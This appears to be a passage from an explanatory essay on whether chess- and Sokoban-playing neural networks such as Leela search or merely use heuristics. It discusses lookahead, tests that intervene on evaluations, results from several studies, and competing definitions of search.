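Another possible line between heuristic and search is the step from one ply of look-ahead to none, but it is less clear-cut because the number of plies depends on where the search ends and the evaluation begins. A six-ply search is also a one-ply search with a five-ply search as its evaluation function. *Approximation in Value Space* (2019) describes the general case for planning problems, where looking ℓ steps ahead is a special case of looking one step ahead, with the solution to an (ℓ − 1)-step problem as the evaluation.

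Evaluation can replace even the last ply of search. Ruoss and colleagues' state-value player generates the position after each move, but their action-value player scores each move without generating the position it leads to. If both networks were perfect and the action-value network scored a move at 60%, the state-value network would score the resulting position at 40% for the opponent, so the two players would always rate the same moves best.

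The two candidate lines also separate different things.

| | Represents a future state | Represents no future state |
|---|---|---|
| Compares options | Minimax; trying and testing each take in the counter game | Take-the-best |
| Doesn't compare options | Following a single forced line in chess | The remainder rule; a stored table |

Both lines are principled because each marks where an ability disappears. An evaluation can't affect the choice when there is only one option, and a procedure can't respond to predictions about future states if it doesn't consider any. But the line between one option and two is more important to a definition of search than look-ahead is, because many searches, such as trying different numbers in an equation, don't involve the future.

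A better version of the gradual argument changes something that doesn't come in whole numbers. Suppose a program gives each move the score

(1 − w) × habit + w × evaluation,

where w is between 0 and 1. Habit gives move A 0.6 and move B 0.4, while the evaluation gives A 0 and B 1. The program plays B only if w is above 1/6. With a smaller w, no change in the evaluations within the range from 0 to 1 can make it play B here, but they could still decide between moves that habit rates almost equally. As w shrinks, the evaluations matter in fewer and fewer positions.

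A line still exists at w = 0, despite the gradual argument. But a program with w = 0.001 would almost always play as if it had no evaluations, so two programs on opposite sides of a line may be nearly identical in practice.

### The redescription argument

Another argument counts every procedure that gives one answer as a search. Any such procedure can be said to maximise a score that is 1 for the answer it gives and 0 for every other. The remainder rule then "chooses" the take with the highest score. If choosing a maximum is search over the possible outputs, then the remainder rule searches, and so does a stored table.

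After seeing a procedure's answer, an observer can always make up a score that ranks it highest. A top score therefore doesn't show that the procedure found the answer by comparing scores. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer avoids this problem because it is based on the algorithm instead of the result.

Two thermostats show the difference between a heuristic and a search. The simple one turns the heating on whenever the room is colder than its target. It never scores "on" or "off", though one could describe it as choosing between them. The other does a small search. It predicts the temperature for each setting and picks the setting whose prediction is closer to the target. Suppose the room is at 18°C, the target is 20°C, and the second thermostat predicts 19.5°C with the heating on and 17.5°C with it off. Both thermostats turn the heating on. Now suppose someone rewires the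 system so that "on" cools the room, and updates the prediction for "on" to 16.5°C. The predicting thermostat switches to "off", while the simple one stays at "on".

The redescription argument is more persuasive for policy networks, which do compute a score for every move. Raising a move's score enough just before the choice will change which move is chosen, whether or not the network has looked ahead. A useful test for lookahead therefore has to change something earlier, such as the information about where a move leads.

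### Testing the intermediate steps

Researchers can change the goal, the computing time or the evaluation of one option, and see whether the choice changes. The table gives the expected results for fully specified procedures.

| Procedure | Responds to a change in one option's evaluation | Responds to a new goal | Gets worse with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter game: full tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |
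| Chess program that always looks one ply ahead | Yes | Yes, with a new evaluation function | No extra time to remove |
| Simple thermostat | Has no such evaluation | Yes | No extra time to remove |
| Square-root program that refines one estimate | Has no such evaluation | No | Yes |
| Counter game: remainder | Has no such evaluation | No | No extra time to remove |

Only the change in evaluation distinguishes the procedures that compare options from the others, and it has to target one option. Changing the remainder from 1 to 2 partway through the calculation also changes the move, but no number in that calculation is an evaluation of taking two counters. In the try-and-test procedure, by contrast, a researcher can make the test reject 20 and accept 19, and the player will then take two.

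This test is much harder to run on a trained network, because nobody knows in advance whether it stores an evaluation or where. NicholasKees and janus also doubt that researchers can always change one belief without disturbing others. They ask what it would mean to make a network believe that a king is safe without affecting everything else it represents about the position, or to make it believe that 2 + 2 = 5 without ruining its arithmetic.

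A change can also have no effect on a network that does look ahead. Jenner and colleagues found that the square of the opponent's reply mattered much less than the square of the player's move after it. One explanation they suggest is that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse. A change would affect the choice only if it made the chosen move look worse or another move look better.

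Leela's final choice of move may also be too coarse a measure of look-ahead. In the puzzles where Leela's later layers override the winning move, that move still has some probability. Sandmann and colleagues reasoned that if look-ahead produced this probability, interfering with look-ahead should reduce it, so they could test for look-ahead even though Leela was already playing a different move.

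The evidence from trained networks only partly meets the test. Cruz's results for positions with two good moves are consistent with the network comparing lines, but also with it scoring each move separately. Bush and colleagues showed that a Sokoban network's plan affects its moves, but they did not show that an evaluation determines the plan. Their evidence for evaluation is mainly examples of the network revising its plans.

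Changing the goal or the computing time is less informative. The simple thermostat responds to a new goal, and the square-root program gives a better answer with more time, but neither compares anything.

A network with a fixed number of layers has no time setting to change. The closest substitute is to train networks with different numbers of layers, as Ruoss and colleagues did while keeping the number of parameters constant.

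| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

They suggest that deeper networks may be able to carry out more steps of a search-like computation. The results are compatible with this, but each network was trained separately, and extra layers can also help a network recognise more complicated patterns. The dip at four layers is another reason for caution.

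### Three positions on the boundary

One could draw a sharp line between heuristics and search by saying that a procedure searches if it evaluates at least two options and the evaluations determine its choice. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues similarly define a search algorithm as one that considers many plans and picks the best according to some evaluation. They define a plan separately, as a sequence of actions leading from a start to a goal, so a system can have a plan without having searched for it.

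The best argument for a sharp line between heuristic and search is that the difference between one option and two is real and researchers can test for it. The main difficulty is choosing where to draw the line. Game theorists and biologists put a chess player that scores every legal move on opposite sides, both for sensible reasons. A sharp definition also has to specify what counts as an option, and nobody knows that for a trained network.

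Others may prefer to treat search as a matter of degree. Procedures differ in how many options they compare, how far ahead they look, how much they compute when a choice arises, and how strongly their evaluations affect that choice. This fits the way people build and study such systems. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* describes trees ranging from a single step to the complete game, with the player looking further only where that seems useful. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* describes an overlap between planning methods, which need a model of the environment, and learning methods, which don't. Both look ahead to future events and use them to update estimates of value.

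These dimensions don't add up to a single amount of search. Suppose one program compares 30 moves one ply ahead, and another follows two moves for 15 plies each. Both examine 30 positions, so which one searches more depends on how much breadth counts relative to depth. Some of the dimensions also have a natural zero, such as a single option or evaluations with no effect, so even if search comes in degrees, there can still be a line between a little search and none.

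On the third view, the meaning of "search" depends on why someone is asking. Chess programmers want to know how strong a network is without a separate program exploring moves, so "without search" is a useful label even if the network looks ahead internally. Safety researchers care about the internal computation because they want to know whether a network might pursue an objective in unfamiliar situations. CompCogNeuro, a website on computational neuroscience, uses the word even more broadly. It argues that the only plausible way to search a space with many dimensions is to work on the dimensions directly, without listing their combinations. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations but only 190 pairs, so a network that adjusts each feature in response to the others has far less to compute.

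This view explains why careful researchers can describe the same system differently without disagreeing about how it works. *Selection vs Control* similarly advises readers to study several distinctions separately instead of looking for the one true one. However, evidence for one sense of search can be mistaken for evidence of another. For example, evidence that a network narrows down possibilities, as in CompCogNeuro's sense, is not evidence that it compares plans by an explicit objective, which is the property that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Choosing a purpose also doesn't settle how to classify a system. Even if a safety researcher decides that comparing plans is what matters, experiments still have to establish whether Leela's network does so, and so far they have not.
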